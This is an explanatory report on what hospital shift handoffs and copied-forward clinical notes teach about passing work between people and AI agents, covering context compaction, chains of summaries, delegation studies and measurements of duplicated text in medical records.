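# Lessons from Clinical Handoffs and Copied Notes for Passing Work Between People and AI

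## How work is handed over in hospitals and in AI systems

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work, and the information and responsibility that go with it, from one person or AI agent to another. The sender gives up the work, and the receiver takes it over. In hospitals, handoffs happen whenever a shift ends or a patient moves to another ward. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), a safety alert from the main accreditor of US hospitals, gives an estimate of more than 4,000 handoffs a day for a typical teaching hospital.

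An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Like hospital staff, agents hand over unfinished work. They pass it to people, to other agents and to later sessions of themselves, usually in a short written summary. Hospitals have spent decades studying what goes wrong with short summaries, and have tried many checks, which are fixed steps meant to confirm that a handoff is correct. How much of that experience applies to agents depends on how similar the two kinds of handoff are, so it helps to look at an example of each.

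### A shift change

The Patient Safety Movement Foundation, a US non-profit, uses the example of a 55-year-old smoker with high blood pressure in its 2022 guide to hand-off communication. He or she has come to the emergency department after a week of worsening chest pain. Suppose the day doctor is about to go home. The day doctor and the night doctor find a quiet spot where both can see the written handoff sheet, and the day doctor starts with the sickest patients.

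They follow I-PASS, a handoff method whose letters stand for its five parts. The first is illness severity, and this man needs close watching. The patient summary gives a working diagnosis of unstable angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), normal heart tests so far, and the drugs the team has started, which are aspirin and metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug. The action list for the coming shift is to check his blood pressure after the metoprolol, ask about the pain every hour, and repeat the heart tests in six hours if he is still in the department. The situation awareness and contingency plans are if-then statements. If the pain gets worse, the night doctor should repeat the tests at once, give stated doses of nitroglycerin, morphine and oxygen, and call the catheter team. If his blood pressure stays above 140/90 for another half hour, he gets 5 mg more metoprolol.

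The last part is receiver synthesis, in which the night doctor restates the situation and the plan in their own words and asks questions, while the day doctor listens without interrupting. Read-back is narrower and suits a single drug dose or test result. The receiver repeats the message, and the sender confirms or corrects it before anyone acts.

The night doctor is now responsible for the patient. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), quotes a definition of a handoff in which authority and responsibility pass along with the information. The night doctor checks the blood pressure, works down the list and at some point writes a note for the next team. A quick way to start that note is copy-forward, which means copying all or part of an earlier note into the new one, so that old text reappears as if it were current.

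In its alert, the Joint Commission advises against handing over by paper or computer alone, and asks for a phone or video call when the two people cannot meet. It also asks for a date on every laboratory result and vital sign. Those dates are a simple form of provenance, a record of where each statement came from and when. The reader can use them to find the source record, which is the original evidence behind a summary, such as test results, logs, files or the first instruction.

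Real shift changes are often worse than this one. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the night doctor has more patients, doesn't know most of them, and gets less supervision from senior staff. *Daily handover in surgery* reports that surgical patients go through an average of 15 handoffs in three days. Senders also tend to think the handoff went better than receivers do. In the ten-hospital project behind the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare's *Improving Transitions of Care* (2014), senders rated 21% of handoffs unsuccessful, while receivers rated 37% unsuccessful.

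### A long AI task

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix the fault without touching the live database. That request is already a handoff from a person to an AI. The agent does not receive anything the engineer knows but does not type, such as which fix failed last year.

The agent reads code and logs for hours, and this text fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Before the window is full, the agent hands over to itself through compaction, which replaces its long history with a short summary so that it can keep working. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the software pauses the agent, instructs a language model to summarize the transcript, and replaces the history with the summary.

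*CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents to write better summaries. Compaction starts when the number of tokens (word fragments) left in the window falls below a threshold. With a window of 200,000 tokens and a threshold of 20,000, the agent would stop once its history passed 180,000 tokens. It then resumes with a summary of the older history, plus the most recent turns word for word.

Next the agent asks a second agent to write a test that reproduces the double charge. This is a handoff from AI to AI, and the second agent may see only the brief. When the second agent reports back on the finished test, that is another handoff. Finally, the first agent tells the engineer what caused the fault, what it changed and what it has not tested. After this handoff from AI to person, the engineer has to decide whether to release the fix.

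Compaction is more like a shift change than a move between wards. AHRQ notes that patients change wards because their illness has changed, whereas shifts end at a set time. Compaction similarly happens when the context window is full, so it can force a handoff in the middle of a delicate step. *Beyond Compaction* adds that any new errors arise when the agent has the least room left to find and correct them.

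The damage from losing information during compaction depends on where the work is stored. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents carry on after compaction, coding agents could still use progress saved in the repository. Agents doing search tasks had most of their evidence only in the context window. Agents that lost information often repeated work until their budget ran out.

### Four ways a handoff fails

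A handoff can leave out information the receiver needs. CRICO's *Malpractice Risks in Communication Failures* (2015), a report from the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, describes a 63-year-old man whose family doctor sent him to a lung specialist after pneumonia. Blood tests had hinted at early heart failure, but the doctor left them out of the referral, assuming the specialist would look up the details in the electronic record. The specialist examined the man's breathing, found him well and planned no follow-up. Two days later the man had severe chest pain, and he died in intensive care. In the online shop, the equivalent is a summary that omits the rule about the live database.

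An item can also change during a handover. A 5 mg dose becomes 50, or the word "possible" disappears from in front of a diagnosis. With AI agents, an item's status can change even if its wording doesn't. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that most of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems ask for decisions and next steps. The model writing the summary may therefore make up a plan, and after compaction the agent cannot tell that plan from a fact it had established. Human handovers have the same weakness. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) points out that a free-form summary does not show which statements are supported by system records and which rest on the outgoing worker's memory.

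A handoff can accurately pass on information that was wrong from the start. CRICO describes an emergency doctor who treated two pregnant women from the same car crash, apparently confused them, and put the wrong patient's information in the note that one of them took to her obstetrician. Read-back would not have caught the mistake, because the doctor would have confirmed it. Someone would have had to check the note against the source record or examine the patient again. The same problem arises when an AI agent misreads a log and then accurately summarizes its misreading.

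In the remaining kind of failure, the information is correct and available, but nobody knows whose job it is to act on it. In another CRICO case, a pathology result showing cancer was in the electronic record, but nothing flagged it for the patient's own doctor, and the patient did not hear about it for a year. In the shop, the agent reports that the fix "still needs a load test", and the engineer assumes the agent will run one, but the agent's session has ended.

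### How often poor communication harms patients

Poor communication contributes to about a quarter of patient safety incidents, according to the best current estimate. Keshtkar, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies in *Impacts of Communication Type and Quality on Patient Safety Incidents*. In the 42 studies that counted poor communication as one cause among several, it contributed to a median of 24.0% of incidents, and the middle half of the results ranged from 12.0% to 46.8%. In the other four, it was the only identified cause in a median of 13.2% of incidents. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low or very low, and none of the studies compared better communication with worse.

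People more often quote a different set of numbers, in which communication failures play a part in 30% of US malpractice claims, with 1,744 deaths and $1.7 billion in costs over five years. The Joint Commission printed them in its 2017 alert, and AHRQ cites the Joint Commission for the claims and the deaths. The numbers come from CRICO, whose analysts found a communication problem in 7,149 of 23,658 cases filed from 2009 to 2013. *Why Communication Matters*, a CRICO blog post about the same cases, gives the death count. The $1.7 billion includes money insurers had set aside for open cases.

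These numbers cover communication breakdowns in general, not just handoffs, and include poor informed consent and unsympathetic answers to complaints. Of the 7,149 cases, about 57% involved a breakdown between clinicians, 55% involved one between a clinician and a patient, and 12% involved both. Yet the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, citing the Joint Commission, attributes the same deaths and dollars to "inadequate handoffs". The stated cause changed as one organization copied the figures from another, and someone who reads only the guide can't tell.

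The numbers do not show that poor communication caused the injuries, either. CRICO's analysts reviewed care that had already led to a claim and noted which problems were present. They had no comparison group of similar patients whose clinicians communicated well. An unsympathetic answer, for example, may explain why a patient sued without having caused the injury.

*Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022), led by Kate Humphrey of Boston Children's Hospital, offers the closest thing to an estimate for handoffs in particular. The researchers randomly sampled older claims, from 2001 to 2011, in the same CRICO database. They found communication failures in 49% and judged that 40% of those involved a failed handoff, which makes about one claim in five. The other analysis of that database found 30%, which suggests that the result depends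 heavily on the reviewers' definitions, though the years differ too. On the 50 cases that two people reviewed, they agreed 81% of the time. The study also concluded that a handoff tool could have averted most of the failures. Christopher Landrigan, a co-author, co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, according to *Improving patient handoffs helps reduce malpractice claims*.

The claim that 80% of serious medical errors come from bad handoffs is much less trustworthy. A press release from the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010) said that an "estimated 80 percent" of such errors *involve* miscommunication during handoffs, and gave no source. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* makes the stronger claim that handoffs are "responsible for" the 80%. A review by Clapper and Ching provides evidence against both claims. According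 to PSNet's *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication* (2019), communication errors were common in only 3 of the 42 studies in the review.

Low figures can also mislead. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), which covers 1,575 reports of serious harm, lists 7,774 contributing factors for 776 falls, or about ten per fall. Poor handoff communication makes up only 6% of those factors, but that is about 470 mentions, enough to cover more than half of the falls if no fall is counted twice. Reporting is also voluntary, and the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency.

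### Where hospitals and AI systems differ

An agent can often pass on the full record easily, because almost everything it has read or done already exists as text. Software can keep that text outside the context window for the agent to search when needed, an approach that *You don't need long context* (2026) supports. A hospital chart is less complete, because much of what the day doctor saw and suspected never gets into it. But a doctor or agent with access to a record may still overlook information in it. CRICO's lung specialist also had an electronic record to consult, and models use distant information less well as their context grows.

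Researchers can also rerun an agent on the same task with a different handoff, which they can't do with a patient's night in hospital. This makes it far easier to show that a handoff caused an outcome in work done by agents than in medicine. *CompAct-Bench*, for example, takes tasks that agents completed successfully, compacts the history partway through and tests whether an agent can still finish from there. Rerunning an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, though, and a customer it charged twice still needs a refund.

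In other ways the agent is worse off. After a poor handoff, the night doctor can still remember the patient from yesterday, notice that he looks grey, or ask him questions. An agent may have only the text in front of it. It can reopen files and logs if it has access to them, but it needs a reason to look, and *Beyond Compaction* notes that errors cannot be detected from the compacted text alone.

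The sender may also no longer exist when the receiver has a question. The first item on the Joint Commission's list of what a handoff must contain is the sender's contact information, and one hospital in the ten-hospital project found that handoffs failed partly because receivers could not reach the sender afterwards. A receiver can phone the day doctor, but the second agent in the shop example may have ended its session as soon as it delivered its test. After compaction, the version of the agent that had the whole history in view is gone. If someone saved the log, a new session can work out an answer, but only from what the log contains.

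## How information is lost when summaries are made from summaries

*An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) tested three ways for junior doctors to hand over patients. The doctors handed over 12 simulated patients five times in a row. When they only talked, 2.5% of the information survived all five handovers. When they also took notes, 85.5% survived. With a printed sheet containing all the patients' details, 99% survived.

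### How losses multiply

Each doctor in such a chain can pass on only what reached them. If every handoff keeps the same share r of the information it starts with, n handoffs in a row keep r^n. On that assumption, r in the experiment is the fifth root of the share that survived.

| Method | Left after 5 handoffs | Implied r | Predicted after 15 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 2.5% | 0.48 | 0.002% |
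| Speech and notes | 85.5% | 0.97 | 63% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 0.998 | 97% |

The last column uses 15 handoffs because *For Residents, by Residents*, an article about building a handoff tool at a community hospital, gives that number for a five-day hospital stay. If each handoff kept 97% of the information, more than a third would be gone after 15, even though few people would notice the 3% missing from any one handoff.

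The rate of 0.48 for speech isn't far from what other researchers have seen. *Measured and perceived handover effectiveness among nurse, paramedic and medical students* (2018) covers 18 simulated handovers, in which the different groups of students passed on between 50% and 80% of the data items. Five handoffs in a row at those rates would leave between 3% and 33% of the items. The students most often omitted background information and the patient's response to treatment.

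The formula assumes that r is the same at every handoff, which is probably false. HospiMedica's *Hospital Patients Suffer During the Shift Shuffle* reports on a study of 64 handover sessions in which the night shift spent less than half as long handing over each patient as the day shift spent on the same patients, and discussed treatment plans and test results less often.

Some facts are also more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of getting through each handoff and the other half have a 30% chance. The first handoff then keeps 60% of the facts. After five handoffs, 30% remain, compared with 8% if every fact had a 60% chance each time. More remain because most of the facts lost early are the ones with a 30% chance, so later handoffs lose a smaller share of what is left.

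*Lost Before Translation* (2026) shows this pattern in AI chains, following information through 100 successive rewrites. Words that express uncertainty disappeared quickly. For dates, vote counts and people's names, it took 7 to 57 rewrites to lose half of the items, yet 25% to 50% were still there at the end. If details had kept halving every seven rewrites, almost none would have been left. The formula r^n, where each of n handoffs keeps a share r of the information, therefore illustrates how fast small losses can build up. It is less useful for predicting losses over a long chain, because the rate measured at one handoff may not hold at the fifteenth.

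The printed sheet did well because the fifth doctor read the same text as the first, with no retelling in between. But unlike real patients, the simulated ones did not change between cycles. *For Residents, by Residents* cites earlier research that found half of handoff documents are out of date within six hours on an average night shift, mostly because of drug changes, and only 40% are current by morning. Somebody has to keep rewriting the sheet, working from either the last sheet or the patient's record.

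### Eight lives and a 300-character note

An agent that runs long enough faces the same choice, because from the second compaction onward, each new summary is partly a summary of the previous one.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the harm this does when agents have to work something out for themselves. The experiment used 56 "worlds", small text programs with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent doesn't complete the operation correctly within three moves, everything stops. Nothing on the screen explains these rules, and the agent doesn't know the goal.

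One attempt at a world is a "life", which allows a median of 33 moves and earns between 0 and 5 marks. Only the rules carry over from one life to the next. The layout changes, so remembering a successful sequence of moves doesn't help.

Each world also has a designer's note that fits all its rules into 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with that note and in 0.6% without it. A note of that length can therefore hold all the rules in a form an agent can use.

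Liu then compared two ways of playing eight lives. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each received only a 300-character note from the agent before it. Each agent based its own note on the note it had inherited and the life it had played.

All six models learned less in the chain than with their full history. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol averaged 1.96 marks with no help. Over the last four lives, it averaged 4.41 with its full history and 3.77 in the chain, so the chain lost 0.64 of the 2.45 marks gained from the full history, or 26%. Across the six models, this share ranged from 19% to 48%. By its eighth life, a chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives.

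Unlike the single agent, the chain brings in a new agent each time, cuts the history to 300 characters, and bases each note on an earlier note instead of on the evidence. To separate the effects of these differences, Liu ran two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives (every screen and action, but not the earlier agents' reasoning). In the other, each new agent still received only 300 characters, but the agent writing the note could read the complete record first.

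These chains were expensive to run, so Liu concentrated on the ten worlds where each model had lost the most. The table breaks down the loss in those worlds, in marks per life.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

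Replacing the agent with a new one reduced performance little or not at all. With gpt-6-astra, newcomers who read the full record did slightly better than the agent that had been working from the start. Condensing the record into 300 characters once reduced performance for every model, but for the two stronger models, the largest part of the loss came from writing new notes from earlier notes. Letting the writer see the record, without allowing a longer note, recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol, 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra.

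The 70% and 82% are probably a little too high, because they come from the ten worlds where a chain did worst. In some of those worlds the chain was merely unlucky, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. The result for gpt-6.1-sol avoids this problem because it covers all 56 worlds. There, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

### Why better instructions did not help

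Liu found that giving the writer the record improved scores more than changing the request for the note did. The tests used gpt-6.1-sol on its ten worst worlds, where the ordinary chain scored 1.65 marks. Asking each agent to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised the score to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open lowered it to 1.57. Giving the writer the record, with the ordinary request, raised it to 3.47.

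The notes gpt-6.1-sol wrote after its first life stated 30% of a world's rules correctly. This share rose to 50% by the fifth life and then stopped rising. A rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Wrong rules were rare, but the next note repeated 60% of them and corrected only 16%.

Given these figures, the formula needs an extra term for the rules that agents rediscover after a note has lost them. If x is the share of rules in the current note, r the chance that a rule survives, and s the chance that the next agent finds a missing one, then the share in the next note should be rx + s(1 − x). The share settles at s/(1 − r + s), where losses and discoveries balance. With r = 0.89 and s = 0.14, that is 56%, close to the 50% where the notes leveled off. Forgetting less or discovering more would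 raise that share, but Liu's agents were already fairly good at remembering.

They were bad at discovering because each had seen only one life. Suppose the online shop double-charges customers only when their bank is slow to respond during the nightly backup. In one session the agent sees a slow bank, and in another it sees a charge go wrong during a backup. The agent has no reason to think either detail matters, so it leaves both out of its summaries, and a later session that might have connected them never sees them. Asking for a more careful summary doesn't help much, because the writer doesn't know which details will matter.

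If this explanation is right, the loss should disappear in worlds that can be learned in one or two lives, and it nearly did. The chain lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve alone within two lives, and 1.01 marks in the 23 that it solved only after the fourth life or not at all. Stronger models also lost marks, but in harder worlds.

Longer notes helped much more, which limits how far the results apply to real systems. With 1,500 characters instead of 300, the ordinary chain's score rose from 1.65 to 3.83 marks, slightly above the score for 300-character notes written from the record. Increasing the length to 3,000 characters brought no further improvement. A longer note has room for odd observations that nobody understands yet. Real compaction summaries are usually much longer than 300 characters, but they also cover much more than a game with half a dozen rules.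 Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in software engineering.

People may also cope better than models do. Liu's design follows a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, but their players could pass on a route, which Liu's agents could not do.

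### Why a later reader cannot restore what a message left out

Even a clever receiver can make up for a poor summary only by finding evidence somewhere else. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, and the day doctor has a test result that settles which. The result carries two bits of information, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick one of four. The day doctor writes only that it is "one of the first two", which carries one bit. However many times the night doctor rereads the note, they will still have to guess between two diseases. If the night doctor then writes "probably something infectious" for the morning team, more is lost, and the morning team cannot recover the test result from that sentence.

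The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, B the evidence that the first agent saw, and M₁, M₂ and so on the messages along the chain, each written only from the one before. Then

I(Y; B) ≥ I(Y; M₁) ≥ I(Y; M₂) ≥ …

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The quantity can stay level or fall at each step, but it can't rise, so the losses along the chain add up.

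*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies this to decisions. Whatever the penalty for mistakes, the best possible decision based on the last message is on average no better than the best one based on the original evidence. Forecasters often use a logarithmic penalty, which is larger the less probability a forecast gave to the right answer. With that penalty, the gap between the two decisions' average penalties is exactly I(Y; B | M), the information about the answer Y that the evidence B contains and the last message M lacks.

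The proof compares ideal decision-makers, and it applies only when nobody adds new evidence along the way. An agent that runs a test or looks something up can end up knowing more than the agent before it, but a second opinion based on the same summary adds no new evidence. Ao and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions about 200 invented entities, and it answered 24.3% correctly, about what guessing would give. When it had a tool to look the entities up, it answered 82.7% correctly.

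*Lost Before Translation* reports an attempt to recover lost details by rewriting. After the 100 rewrites, the researchers asked the model to present what was left to a human reader. The number of details rose from 8.7 to 8.8.

### From 90.7% to 22.5% in five stages

Ao and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls along a chain of AI agents, and their result has become a common example of how badly delegation can go. They gave gpt-4.1-mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model, 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The model got 90.7% right when it answered alone. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents working in sequence, and was 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

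The set-up explains much of this collapse. The first agent could answer nine questions in ten, but the researchers told it to write two or three paragraphs analyzing the question and the fields of knowledge it drew on, and not to answer. The later agents never saw the question. In the three-agent version, the second reasoned about the options using only the analysis, and the third chose a letter using only the second agent's text. If the first agent did not list the options, the later agents could not determine what "C" stood for.

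In another version, the first agent passed on four numbers, its probabilities for A, B, C and D. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents using numbers scored 75.2%, and three using prose scored 58.1%. The researchers attributed the difference to the more structured message. But an agent that gives option B a probability of 95% has answered the question, which the prose agent was told not to do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

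Agents that only repeat a message lose far less. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found that a strong model retained at least 97.3% of the facts in a twelve-fact brief after six handoffs. Zeng attributes the greater losses in studies like Ao's to agents transforming the content instead of only restating it.

An agent that turns evidence into an analysis, a plan or advice has to choose what to keep, whereas one that restates a list can check off each item without deciding whether it matters. The agent chooses for its own task, and a later agent with a different task may need facts it left out. Analyzing the material causes this loss only when the analysis replaces the material. In one of Zeng's tests, each agent first had to work out which item was most urgent and then pass on the whole brief, and the share of facts preserved changed by less than two percentage points.

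In practice, delegation usually falls between these two extremes. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared a single agent with search tools to systems in which one agent delegates the searching to others. A system that could choose to delegate did worse than the single agent in 22 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and time period, and better in 7. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, the single agent was about as accurate as on questions about earlier events. The delegating systems lost about 10 percentage points but remained far more accurate than guessing.

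### When rewriting from the record fails

These results support writing each new summary from the record rather than from the last summary. Liu recommends this, and the information limit explains why it should work, since each new summary is then one step from the evidence no matter how many came before. This approach can still fail, and sometimes it isn't possible.

The full record may be too long for a single writer to read in one go. Liu's records were short. A typical life has at most 33 screens of about 190 characters, so seven lives come to under 50,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 tokens. If the coding agent in the shop has a 200,000-token window, the full record no longer fits in it by the third compaction.

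Even when a full record fits, a model may not be able to use it well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a further loss of information, within the model itself. The data processing inequality guarantees that the full record contains at least as much information as any summary of it. But a model that overlooks half of a long record is in effect using a damaged copy, and a well-designed team of agents that passes on selected parts can do better. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly found that models sometimes struggled to use messages from other agents even when the messages were complete. In Liu's experiment, too, the weaker gpt-5.6-terra gained less from access to the record than the stronger models did.

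Rereading also takes more work each time because the record grows. If an agent writes eight summaries, each after an equal stretch of work, and reads the whole record for each, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 stretches instead of 8. Liu argues that keeping the record uses storage, not context. This is true for the agent that receives the summary, but the agent that writes it still has to read the whole record. When nobody can keep or reread the record, Liu's next-best choice is a longer summary.

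If the receiver can look things up later, the summary doesn't have to contain everything, but choosing what to include is harder than it seems. Ao and colleagues describe a case with ten ordinary resources, each of which may or may not be available, and one backup hidden in one of 1,024 places. The report has room for ten bits, enough to record either which ordinary resources are available or where the backup is. Each ordinary resource is more likely to be needed than the backup, so reporting on those ten gives the receiver the best chance of acting straight away. But if someone needs the backup, the receiver may have to check 1,023 places. If the report gives the backup's location instead, no request takes more than one check. The summary that looks best when it is written can therefore lead to a long search later. In the shop, the agent can leave out the contents of a file, which a later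 session can open again, but should keep the one odd log entry that took three hours to find.

Rewriting from the record doesn't help when the record is wrong. Liu's records were accurate because the program produced every screen. People write hospital records, and the emergency doctor who mixed up two pregnant women put the mistake into the record, so even a careful rewrite would have preserved it. *For Residents, by Residents* cites a finding that four out of five handoff sheets contain at least one error, most often a missing drug. Someone who starts from the patient's drug chart can put that drug back, but someone who starts from yesterday's sheet will probably leave it out again. However, much of a patient's record consists of earlier clinicians' notes, which are themselves summaries, so a clinician who works from those notes may just be writing another summary of summaries.

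## How copied notes spread errors

Copying an old note forward keeps everything in it, including anything that was wrong or has stopped being true. This is nearly the opposite of how a chain of summaries fails, where each rewrite leaves things out. The next reader of a copied note gets plenty of text but can't tell which parts anyone has checked today.

### Why clinicians copy

In US record systems, each author is expected to write a new note for every visit or hospital day. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, argue that this design explains much of the copying. A doctor who wants an important fact to stay visible has to put it in each new note, and copying is the quickest way to do that.

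For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one Oregon medical center. One called the copying tools "a survival mechanism". Interviewees said copying helps teams coordinate and preserves exact wording, which matters for text such as a radiologist's report. But all 22 said it can add errors to notes, and many called it a "necessary evil".

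Copying isn't always careless. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, a systematic review by Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), describes a check of 60 hospital patients' charts in which 372 notes contained copied material. The writers had substantially edited the text in nearly 90% of those notes, and only six notes were unchanged copies. The review also cites a large survey in which 82% of physicians wanted to keep copying.

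The evidence that copying saves time is mostly clinicians' own opinion. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) cites outpatient research in which doctors who copied did not finish their charts sooner and sometimes did more of the work after hours. That doesn't prove copying slows doctors down, because doctors who are already behind may copy more.

If a ban stopped doctors from copying and nothing else changed, readers would have to search many more notes for the same facts. Steinkamp and colleagues found that notes of telephone calls, which contain little copied text, average only 42 new words each, while admission notes average 798. A reader would need to open about 12 telephone notes to find 500 new words.

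### How copied statements become misleading

Some statements in a patient's notes stay true longer than others. Hersh (2007), in *Copy and Paste*, would let doctors copy verified records of past illnesses and operations, but not the findings of a physical examination, because the patient's condition may have changed since the exam.

Robert Hirschtick, a physician at Northwestern University, told American Medical News (2013) about meeting the family of a patient in a coma and remarking that the patient was only on the third day of recovery from surgery. The operation had taken place more than a month earlier, but his colleagues had copied forward the phrase "post-op day No. 2" for five and a half weeks. The phrase was true only on the day someone first wrote it, but every copy would have stayed true if that person had written the date of the operation instead.

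A statement that was never true can also become established. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE", which the emergency doctor took to mean pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor ordered a chest scan to look for another clot, but when he went to explain why, the patient said he had never had one. The doctor then searched the record and found that "PE" had first appeared nearly ten years earlier, where it clearly stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted it under the patient's medical history by mistake, and other clinicians had carried it forward ever since.

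Many copies of an entry can look like many doctors agreeing. Suppose one in 100 men like this patient has had a lung clot, and a doctor is 20 times as likely to record one for a man who had it as for a man who didn't. A single entry then raises the probability of a past clot from 1% to about 17%. If three doctors each questioned the patient independently and recorded a clot, the probability would be about 99%. If two of the three entries were copied from the first, the probability would still be about 17%, because copying adds no evidence. A reader who can't tell copies from independent findings doesn't know whether the probability is 17% or 99%.

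Hirschtick suggests that doctors feel less responsible for notes they sign with a mouse click than they did for notes they wrote by hand, so responsibility for copied text falls to unnamed earlier authors. Tsou and colleagues cite a survey of 143 dermatology trainees in which 83% said they had copied another author's patient history without confirming it. Sometimes nobody can tell how an error entered the record. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a man whose record contained his wife's gynecological history, and offers only two guesses about how it got there.

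Even after someone finds an error, its copies remain in the record. Steinkamp and colleagues point out that there may be too many to correct, and that clinicians have no way to mark old text as wrong. The emergency doctor added a statement that the patient had never had a pulmonary embolism. Hirschtick doubted that this would be enough, since the record now contained one correction and years of entries that contradicted it.

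### A drug that nobody ordered

The man with the false history was not harmed, but Hersh describes a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who was. She entered a teaching hospital with diarrhea and dehydration after chemotherapy. Unlike the man, she really had had a pulmonary embolism, years before, after hip surgery. The last line of the admitting intern's note said she would receive injections of heparin, which helps prevent clots, but nobody ordered it.

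The next day, another team took over her care, and its intern copied the plan into a new note. Doctors copied that note on four consecutive days, and a resident and the senior physician also signed it. She went home without having received a single dose of heparin. Two days later she was back in the hospital, short of breath, with a pulmonary embolism. Someone discovered the missed doses only then, by checking the drug record from her first stay.

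The line about heparin was originally a plan. After the change of team, the same words were easy to read as a description of treatment already under way. The error was visible only in the source record, which here was the list of drugs the nurses had given.

Even in this case, it is hard to say how much of the harm came from copying. The first mistake was failing to order the heparin. If doctors had had to write the plan afresh each morning, they might have checked the drug record, or they might have written "heparin" from memory. Heparin lowers the risk of a clot but doesn't eliminate it, so the patient might have had one anyway. Hersh sees the underlying problem as the gap between written plans and actual orders, and recommends automatic reminders for treatments that doctors often forget.

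### How much of the record is copied

The largest count comes from Steinkamp and colleagues, who analyzed all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. Their software checked every run of ten consecutive words and counted all ten as duplicated if the same run had appeared earlier in that note or in an earlier note about the same patient. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. If each duplicate came from the most recent note containing the same words, as the researchers assumed, 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author.

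The method misses paraphrases, so it underestimates repetition. But it also counts shared template wording as duplication between authors, even if neither copied the other.

The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method may account for part of that rise, because the collection begins in January 2015 and notes from that year had fewer earlier notes to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) largely avoids this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note about the patient. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median overlap rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, a smaller rise over a longer period. The median note grew by 60%, from 401 to 642 words.

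Duplicated text may not have been copied. Researchers can check with software that logs how each character entered a note. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* describes such a tool at the University of California San Francisco. The American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat* reports the results for 23,630 notes that doctors and students at the university wrote over eight months in 2016. Rule's team and Grattan's team had similar logs in Oregon.

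| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Imported or templated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, San Francisco, 2016 | 18% | 46% | 36% | American Medical Association |
| Outpatient notes, Oregon, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% | Rule and colleagues |
| Intensive care notes by trainees, Oregon, 2017–2022 | 16% | 50% | 34% | Grattan and colleagues |
| Intensive care notes by senior doctors, Oregon, 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 57% | Grattan and colleagues |

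In the outpatient clinics, much of the repetition probably came from templates. In intensive care, the share of trainees' note text that was copied rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Day-to-day workload explains little of the copying, since the copied share was barely higher when trainees had more notes to write than usual (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match).

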